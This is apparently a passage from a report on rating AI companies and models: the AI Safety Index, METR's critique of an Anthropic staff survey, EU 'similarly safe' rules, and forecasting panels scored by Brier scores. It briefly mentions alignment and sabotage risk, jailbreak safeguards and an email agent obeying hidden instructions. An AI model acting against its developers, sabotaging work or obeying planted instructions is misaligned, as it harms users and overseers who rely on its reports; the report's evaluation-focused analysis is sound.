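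The objection is partly fair. One indicator measures whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through extra training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But the objection doesn't explain most of Mistral's grades. A developer of open models can still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities before release and protect whistleblowers. Those steps arguably matter more for an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it if someone finds a problem later.

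Mistral could also have made its case in the survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told AFP that it had contacted the company many times without a response. Z.ai, which also releases open models, did answer and scored 0.88 against Mistral's 0.33. Z.ai's score is still poor, so the comparison doesn't rule out a bias against open models, but it shows that developers of open models don't all get the same score.

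### A panel with a cause

The institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. Axios notes that several panel members share the institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute replies that independent experts, not its own staff, assign the grades, and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But it also chose the indicators, and reviewers who own no shares in an AI company can still have strong opinions about it.

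The clearest signs of the institute's influence are two of the ten indicators on information sharing. Companies score points on one by answering the institute's own survey, and on the other by endorsing an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. If reviewers weigh all ten indicators equally, these two make up about 3% of the total score. That is too little to affect most places in the ranking, but a company could reasonably ask why it should earn any credit for agreeing with the organisation assessing it.

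Shared pessimism among the reviewers, as among worried volunteers on any panel, would probably affect the order of the companies less than the finding that none did better than a C+. Leaving out existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's cause, doesn't change the order of the top four companies. The institute could best answer this criticism by recruiting a few reviewers who think the extreme risks are exaggerated, much as Righetti picked biosecurity experts with differing published views.

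The institute's grades show little sign of commercial favouritism. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, supported the institute in its early years (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), but its panel has given xAI an F.

### What a buyer can take from a company's grade

A company's overall score combines evidence about its models with evidence about its lobbying, legal structure and plans for the distant future, so it is not a safety rating for the company's products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) agrees that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. Every product from one developer gets the same score, including an old model with known faults. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. For risk assessment, the panel looked at models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer ones have since replaced.

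If the ministry wants to use the index to choose its email agent, it should start from the criterion it is trying to rate. If that criterion is how openly each developer reports serious faults, the ministry's experts can read the evidence under the incident reporting indicator in the grading sheets and score it themselves. A D+ for existential safety wouldn't help them decide whether an agent will forward a confidential file. They also shouldn't add the overall score to their own ratings for product safety and transparency, because it already includes benchmark results and disclosure, and adding it would count both twice.

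### Narrower ratings and checklists

SaferAI, which ran the Cybench pilot, also rates AI companies, but only on their published safety frameworks. It assesses how well a company identifies risks, analyses them against clear thresholds, treats them and assigns responsibility for them. This narrow rating is easier to interpret than the AI Safety Index, which combines frameworks with benchmark scores and lawsuits. But the rating reveals less about behaviour, because a company can write an excellent framework and ignore it.

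Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher working alone, runs AI Lab Watch, where he tracks what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks. On a separate site, AISafetyClaims.org, he examines the companies' claims about the safety of their models. Because he does all the work, every company faces the same standard, and readers know whom to question about a judgement. But there is no second reviewer to catch his mistakes, and updates depend on his time. When the institute published its index in July 2026, he had not updated either site since September 2025.

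The AI Safety Index shares evidence with these ratings, so it is not independent of them. The institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, along with much of the evidence for them, and left only the scoring to its own panel. It also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, adding later work and companies that Stein-Perlman didn't cover. Sharing evidence saves effort, but an error in it could lower the same company's grade in more than one rating.

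Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more structured way to grade frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Their rubric gives a framework a separate grade from A to F on each of seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make the criteria concrete. The criteria cover whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. Separate grades distinguish a strong plan that nobody can verify from a weak plan that anyone can inspect, whereas the AI Safety Index might give both a C for safety frameworks.

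The rubric's creators suggest applying it through a survey, a Delphi study or an audit. A survey is quick, but participants in a Delphi study exchange reasons, which might have helped with the disagreement over missing whistleblowing evidence. An audit best addresses the worry that companies are graded on what they publish, because only an auditor with access to the company can check whether staff follow the framework. However, it is also the only method that a company can block by refusing access.

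The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers from Stanford and other American universities, replaces most of this judgement with a checklist of 100 indicators. Each indicator covers one fact about a developer's main model, and the developer gets one point if it discloses that fact. Two people who apply the checklist to the same documents should get nearly the same total, and a developer that disputes its score can point to a specific line. But every fact has equal weight, however little it matters for safety.

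According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), AI companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Some of the fall may come from new indicators and new companies rather than from companies disclosing less. For example, the 2025 edition assessed xAI for the first time, and its low score would reduce the average even if every other company disclosed as much as before. Comparing only the companies and indicators that appear in both editions would show how much disclosure declined.

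The checklist measures only disclosure, as its creators intend. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't mean its models are safe, and a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a dangerous product. The results are still relevant to Mistral's argument about openness. Exame reports that DeepSeek and Meta got low scores although they have released open models, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what data went into it or how people use it. Outsiders can test such a model but may still know very little about how its developer works.

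### Grading tools instead of companies

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, graded 57 leading tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). The tools are specialised AI models that scientists use for work such as designing proteins. The index puts 13 of them in its group of greatest concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could obtain and run them.

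The researchers selected leading tools, so the share of about 23% (13 of 57) doesn't apply to biological AI in general. Weaker tools are probably less dangerous, and there are many more of them. The figure is more useful for deciding which tools governments and developers should examine first.

Grading a tool avoids mixing a product's properties with its maker's lobbying, but it raises the question of how to combine what the tool could contribute to misuse with how easily someone could get it. As with malware and safeguards, assessors should judge the two together instead of adding separate scores. They can ask how much the tool would add to the abilities of the people who could get it.

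Grades for biological tools are harder to publish than grades for companies. The AI Safety Index relies on publicity to put pressure on companies, but a detailed ranking of biological tools, with reasons, could show an attacker which one to download. It is safer to publish the method and the totals, and to give sensitive details only to governments and to developers who can act on them. Outsiders can't check the grades without those details, so the organisers should ask a second group of specialists to grade a sample of the tools in confidence, and publish how often the two groups agreed.

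## How developers judge a new model against danger thresholds

Most people who grade AI companies and biological tools are outsiders, but developers must judge their own models before each release. They decide whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one and whether it has crossed a threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. They usually publish their conclusions in a system card, a long report on how they tested the model.

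Committees of senior staff play a large part in these decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, and company councils review the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Delphi, IDEA and SHELF all begin by having experts write down separate estimates before they talk, but neither framework requires committee members to do this.

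### Comparing each model with a stronger one

Anthropic often argues that a new model is acceptable because the company already has a more capable one. Its May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model didn't advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Anthropic argued similarly in its cards for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July. In the July card, the more capable model was Claude Fable 5.

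The argument is reasonable if the stronger model is acceptable and the new one has no new faults. But customers can't use it to judge whether the new model is riskier than the one it replaces. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5's alignment risk, the risk of harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions, was very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A company that upgraded from an older Sonnet would therefore take on more risk, even though Anthropic's frontier hadn't moved.

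These comparisons also carry over any mistake about the stronger model. In the card for *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If that decision was wrong, a later model cleared because it is no more capable than Fable 5 may be over the threshold too. The wording of a judgement can also change when a later card repeats it. The summary of the Fable 5 card described alignment risk as "low", but the Opus 5 card gave that earlier judgement as "very low". There may be an innocent explanation, but a reader who saw only the later card would think the earlier judgement had been more reassuring than it was.

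Developers can change the thresholds between releases. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for rewording its description of the novel-weapons threat in that model's card. The old wording covered models that "significantly help threat actors", while the new one requires a model to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. According to the commentary, the new threshold is harder to cross. It also objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the card but a revision in its policy.

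In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Under the old wording, the model might have crossed the threshold, depending on whether the help extended to novel weapons. A developer that changes a threshold should judge the next model under both versions, so that readers can tell whether a different result comes from the model or from the new definition.

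Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 again puts the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and concludes that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research. The second conclusion depends on how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. If progress is 2.4 times as fast as before, and extra computing power alone would have made it 1.5 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of 1.6, assuming that the two effects multiply. If computing power accounts for a factor of only 1.2, AI has exactly doubled the pace. A panel asked about this threshold should first estimate the effects of other causes of progress, and the organisers should define how many months count as "sustained".

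### Sixteen colleagues and one question

Developers used to rely more on tests for this judgement. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed an internal staff survey after a set of programming problems and two suites of AI research tasks. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of the tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about that model's card, reports that in one experimental set-up the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task with a threshold of 100. The test could no longer rule out the ability it was meant to detect, so the staff survey became the main evidence.

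METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives details of the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could within three months be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

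Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It suggested a more accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't answer.

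Even if all 16 employees had chosen the option covering 0% to 50%, that result wouldn't have shown that the risk was very low. They would have given the same answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%. METR recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1%)", or letting people give any percentage.

Contacting only the people with worrying answers also biases the result. Suppose two employees misread the question. One says the model could replace a researcher when she means it couldn't, and the other makes the opposite mistake. The follow-up corrects only her answer. IDEA's analysts also query odd answers, but everyone then answers again in private. Anthropic could have done the same, or at least contacted some of the employees who gave reassuring answers. METR saw no sign that the company had put strong pressure on the five employees, although it received only summaries of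 the conversations.

The survey's wording leaned in the same direction. Its title named ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards that a worrying result could trigger. Staff read in the opening that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considers the framing and the small sample minor problems, and the wide range of answers a significant one.

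Whether a model could fully replace a researcher may also be the wrong question. METR points out that AI could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without any researcher being fully replaced. A better survey would list the main parts of the job and ask how much of each the model could take over.

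METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi also accepted the release decision, but argued that the system for making such decisions had broken down and that other companies' systems were worse.

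### Whether people can judge their own speed-up

METR's doubts about the survey come partly from an experiment of its own. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. They first listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used the equivalent of a coin toss to decide, for almost every task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

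| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI thus took about 119 minutes with it, while the programmers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. The measured slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what they believed. They went wrong in comparing how long a task took with how long it would have taken without AI, and staff have to make the same comparison when they answer a survey on AI speed-up. The finding doesn't mean that people can't say how long a task took, because the programmers reported the working times themselves.

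The slowdown found in the first trial is now out of date, as are the models it used. Its programmers were also experts in mature projects with high standards, where AI could help less. METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new participants took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

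METR considers these new figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed the tasks where they expected AI to help most. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others let an agent work while they did something else, which made their hours hard to count. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find people who will work without it, so researchers may rely more on surveys and have fewer experiments to check them against.

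People also answer differently depending on what they are asked to estimate. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value when someone uses AI for a task she would never have bothered to do by hand, such as building a data dashboard ten times faster. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

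Even the larger gains on individual tasks don't speed up research by the same amount. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cut the time seven METR technical staff needed for the tasks they used it on by factors of about 1.5 to 13. The paper calls this a soft upper bound on the true benefit, since people also do work that AI doesn't help with. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it five times faster. Coding now takes 8% of the original time and her other work still takes 60%, so she works only about 1.5 times as fast overall. Her overall speed would double if AI made half her work instant.

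In the 2025 trial, people thought AI was more useful than it was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overrated Opus 4.6 and their survey would have overstated the danger, so the trial doesn't show that the survey understated it. But the trial does show that expert users can get even the direction of an effect wrong, and when they do, surveying more of them won't help much. The error also may not cancel out when staff compare two models, because they may have used the old one for months and the new one for days. This is why METR wants developers to report how much access respondents had.

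METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, and asking about value instead of speed. This seems sensible for measuring research pace, though managers may know less about a model's failures than the people who correct them. A developer could ask both groups and have everyone predict the result of a small randomised trial, as a seed question, before seeing it.

### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

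Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. If a developer shows that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk, it doesn't need to have independent outsiders evaluate the model for that risk before release, or give them free access to do so afterwards. If it shows this for every risk, it can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report for the EU's AI Office and doesn't have to publish a summary.

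The reference model must have passed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes this knowledge for a developer's own models and for any model whose weights and other necessary information it can access. A rival's closed model would therefore rarely qualify. The new model must then meet three conditions:

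- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

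Testing can mostly determine whether the second condition is met, though two models that both score 100% on a test may still have very different abilities. A panel would be most useful for the other two conditions. It would need to see both models' safeguards and test records, list the ways each could cause harm, and estimate the difference in risk.

A panel that finds no clear difference in risk between two models hasn't necessarily shown that the new one is similarly safe. Suppose its best estimate is that the new model carries 1.05 times the reference model's risk, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 1.4. The range includes 1, so the panel hasn't shown that the new model is more dangerous. But the range also extends past 1.2, so if a 20% increase would be material, the panel hasn't shown that the new model is similarly safe. The panel should agree on the largest acceptable increase before it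 sees the evidence, then check that the top of its range is below that limit. If finding no clear difference were enough, a small and uncertain panel could judge almost any two models similar. The Code also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information, but doesn't give a number.

Small increases in risk can add up over several releases. If each of five models is 5% riskier than the one before, the last is 28% riskier than the original. The Code seems to limit this, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment shouldn't serve as the next reference. It doesn't say this outright, however, so a panel should always compare the new model with the last one that had a full assessment.

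If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time when new models appear every few weeks. The greater weakness is that the developer makes the initial comparison itself and, if it finds the models similar, no longer needs the outside evaluators who might have disagreed. The developer must justify the comparison to the AI Office, and an outside panel's estimates would make that justification more convincing.

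### When a rival's release relaxes the rules

The European Commission's chapter also exempts a developer from the commitment to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains nothing by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. However, the chapter doesn't specify whether the model must be inferior in every respect. A model that is worse at most tasks but better at designing pathogens would still be worth stealing. A panel should therefore require the downloadable model to outperform the developer's model on every dangerous ability. It should compare the models without safeguards and with the best available prompts and tools, because a thief would use them that way.

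Developers have written similar clauses into their own frameworks. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a model with high-risk capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is a judgement about marginal risk, meaning the risk the change would add when the rival's model is already available.

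To justify weaker safeguards on OpenAI's model, a panel has to show that the rival's model is dangerous, that attackers can get it and use it for the same kind of harm, and that relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would add little risk. Suppose the panel puts the yearly chance of a serious attack at 2% before the rival's release and 5% after it, and thinks that relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would raise it to 5.5%. If six developers each relaxed their safeguards and added half a percentage point, the chance would reach 8%, even though each increase may seem tolerable by itself. The panel should therefore estimate what would happen if other developers followed. It should also reconsider its answer if the rival fixes or withdraws its model.

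### Outside checks on the developer's judgement

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold usually work for the company that wants to sell it. They may own shares in the company, and a worrying answer can delay a release their colleagues have spent months preparing. But they also know the model better than anyone else, so excluding them would lose valuable evidence. It is better to let staff supply facts and estimates while people with no stake in the release choose the questions and handle the answers.

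As an outside reviewer of the Opus 4.6 report, METR rated separately whether Anthropic had shared enough information, whether its reasoning supported its claims, and whether METR agreed with those claims. This let METR accept the conclusion while criticising the argument. METR also caught the inaccurate claim about the survey and expected Anthropic to correct it.

The review came too late to affect the release, though. METR began it officially in March 2026, a month after Opus 4.6 came out, and finished in late April. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It didn't use that right or remove anything from the text, and METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details. Readers can't know how many unfavourable reviews a company with a veto has blocked, so a favourable one proves less than it seems to. The European Commission's chapter sets a stricter limit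 on developers when outsiders test a model after release. Except in unusual cases, a developer can't delay or block the outsiders' findings for more than 30 business days.

In its report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, Anthropic removed passages that it thought would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and said it would show them to some external reviewers. This is reasonable if the reviewers can say publicly whether the hidden passages support the conclusion. Developers have no such reason to withhold the questions in a staff survey. Anthropic gave its questions to METR privately, but readers wouldn't have needed specialist knowledge to see the problem with a lowest option of "<50%". Developers should publish the full wording, the first and final answers without names, and how many people changed their minds after a follow-up.

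An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff, could prevent some of these mistakes before release. She could choose the respondents at random, keep their names from managers and follow up with everyone in the same way. But she might come to sympathise with her hosts or worry about losing access. The European Commission's definition of an independent external evaluator is a useful standard. It requires that the evaluator have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and that the developer not control her conclusions. An embedded evaluator doesn't meet this standard if the developer pays her or can stop her from publishing.

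## Forecasting panels and how accurate they have been

A forecast must name an event and a date. A developer who calls a model's risk "very low" names neither, so later events can hardly prove the claim wrong. If an expert instead gives a 5% chance that a certain event will happen before 1 January 2028, everyone will know by that date whether it did. After enough forecasts like this, they will also know how far to trust her.

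### Turning a comparison into forecasts

To compare systems this way, organisers write the same question about each one and ask for a probability. The event can be an incident, a test result or a finding by outsiders. The ministry could ask how likely each of these is before the end of 2027, once for agent A and once for agent B:

- A public body confirms that someone stole data through the agent.
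- The agent obeys more than 5% of the hidden instructions in an independent laboratory's next test.
- An outside researcher publishes a fault that lets strangers read users' email.

The question about theft covers all public bodies so that the organisers can score it for both agents, although the more popular agent will probably be involved in more thefts. The laboratory test is the fairest comparison because both agents receive the same emails, but it is also the least direct measure of real harm.

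Organisers can borrow a definition of serious harm from the law. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center defined a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Harvard Gazette interview, 2026). Some AI laws use the same thresholds. The researchers' paper, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

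The researchers expect such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This comparison between kinds of system is useful, but "poorly safeguarded" needs to be defined in advance. Otherwise, almost anyone would call a closed model's safeguards poor after it was used in an attack, and the prediction could hardly fail. A panel could avoid this by sorting closed models into well safeguarded and poorly safeguarded groups now, based on their results on a named test.

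### Scoring the forecasters

A forecaster's Brier score over several events is the average of her squared errors:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of events, *p*ᵢ is the probability she gave to event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two forecasters answer the three questions about agent A:

| Event | Did it happen? | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
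|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A fails the laboratory test | Yes | 70% | 95% |
| A researcher publishes a serious fault | No | 30% | 5% |
| A public body confirms a theft | No | 20% | 70% |
| Brier score | | 0.073 | 0.165 |

The bold forecaster was closer on two of the three events, but he loses because he gave the theft a 70% chance and it didn't happen. If it had, he would have won by 0.032 to 0.273. Three events are far too few to show who forecasts better, since a single event can reverse the result.

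A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about real events, superforecasters scored 0.081 in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that automated forecasters have since almost caught up with professional ones. Scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some sets are easier than others.

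Lower Brier scores are better, and forecasters can expect the lowest score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it rises to 0.25. A scoring rule is called proper if people can't expect to improve their score by misreporting their beliefs. Critics say that Cooke's calibration score is not proper.

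The score is much less useful for rare events. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, which is almost no difference, although the first expert thinks the risk is ten times as large. The logarithmic score (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened) separates them better if the disaster does occur, with scores of 4.6 and 6.9. But organisers would have to wait for a disaster to see that difference, and even with 100 independent events that each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none happens.

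### Forecasts with an "if"

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens. Panels use these forecasts for questions about models that don't exist yet or safeguards that nobody has adopted. Organisers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so if a ministry asks what would happen under each of five possible laws and parliament passes one, they can't score the other four answers. Prediction markets have the same problem and have to refund every bet whose condition fails, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains.

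Astral Codex Ten also warns that a conditional forecast doesn't measure a causal effect. Suppose the ministry asks how likely a theft is in 2028 if it is still using agent A then. An expert could reasonably give a low figure, because the ministry would have dropped A after any serious fault, so its continued use is evidence that it is safe. The low figure wouldn't mean that keeping A makes a theft less likely. The ministry should instead ask the expert to imagine that a contract forces it to keep A whatever happens.

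### The 2025 biorisk study

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and studies their accuracy, published the best-known conditional forecasts about AI and biology in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

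The experts then revised that figure for each of 13 scenarios about what language models could do. The median rose to 1.5% for the scenario in which a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

The study's result on safeguards comes from a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median there was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. The institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes model protection as including a requirement to keep the weights closed. Taken at face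 value, these figures mean the measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. But a panel comparing two developers couldn't credit all of this reduction to the one with better safeguards, because screening by DNA suppliers would make misuse of either developer's model harder.

The figures of 0.3% and 1.5% also limit how likely an expert can have thought the virology scenario was. If she gives the scenario a probability *q*, and puts the risk at *r* if it doesn't come true, her overall estimate should be

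0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can be at most 20%. Medians across many experts needn't obey this equation exactly, but the limit fits their forecasts of timing, as most expected the capabilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040. But the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

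This was a rare case of a condition coming true, so the estimated risk should have risen towards 1.5%, but it apparently didn't. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later survey that the same institute planned after August 2025. Its 77 respondents gave a median estimate of 0.3% for almost the same event, although this definition also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The two groups differed, and some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result. They may also have decided that the virology test meant less than the earlier experts had assumed. In any case, people who make a conditional forecast are predicting how they will change their minds, and that prediction may be wrong.

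### What to score when the outcome is years away

Organisers who can't wait to see whether the harm occurs can ask about an early indicator, something they will observe soon that should change the estimate of harm. Suppose an expert gives agent A a 4% chance of causing a major theft by the end of 2028. She also gives testers a 25% chance of breaking its filter by March. She puts the risk of theft at 10% if they break it and 2% if they don't, which is consistent because 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. In March, the ministry can score her forecast about the filter, but it still can't check whether a broken filter makes theft five times as likely.

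Another approach, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what a separate group of skilled people will answer. If the two groups can't communicate, each forecaster's best guide to the other group's answer is usually her own careful estimate. But an expert who has found a flaw nobody else knows about scores better by hiding it. If she thinks the risk is 15% but expects the other group to say 4%, she will score best by answering 4%. Reciprocal scoring therefore works well for questions where everyone has the same evidence, but poorly for finding overlooked dangers.

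A panel can also forecast its own later opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who are surveyed every month. In spring 2026, LEAP asked its experts how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. This gives forecasts about a disputed term a definite outcome to be checked against, although that outcome depends on who is still on the panel.

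Readers can easily misunderstand such questions. LEAP asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each of three descriptions best matched AI progress. An expert might answer 30% for "rapid" because she thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it, or because she is certain that 30% of panellists will. She gives rapid progress a 30% chance only in the first case. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised its report after critics pointed out that the answers should not be treated as probabilities.

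### Forecasts of AI capability

At least one of LEAP's short-term forecasts has been too low. In November and December 2025, LEAP asked its experts to forecast the best score AI would reach in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

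The forecast was too low, but the miss was smaller than the percentages make it look. A reader pointed out below the institute's article that the set had 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them. The forecast of 14% amounts to two, and the leading models had each solved one at the time of the survey. The reader added that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 had added only two to the total. With so few problems, luck can change a model's score a lot.

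LEAP also asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

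That result doesn't prove the experts wrong, but their median would be exact only if progress added just 18 more minutes in over seven months. The survey ran until 11 May, so a few people may have answered after the new figure came out.

An earlier tournament, held from June to October 2022, gives a longer record. The institute had 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts again.

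The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers it knew by 2025. Those about AI included these four:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
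| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these had been plain yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score would have been about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. But all four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate mistakes.

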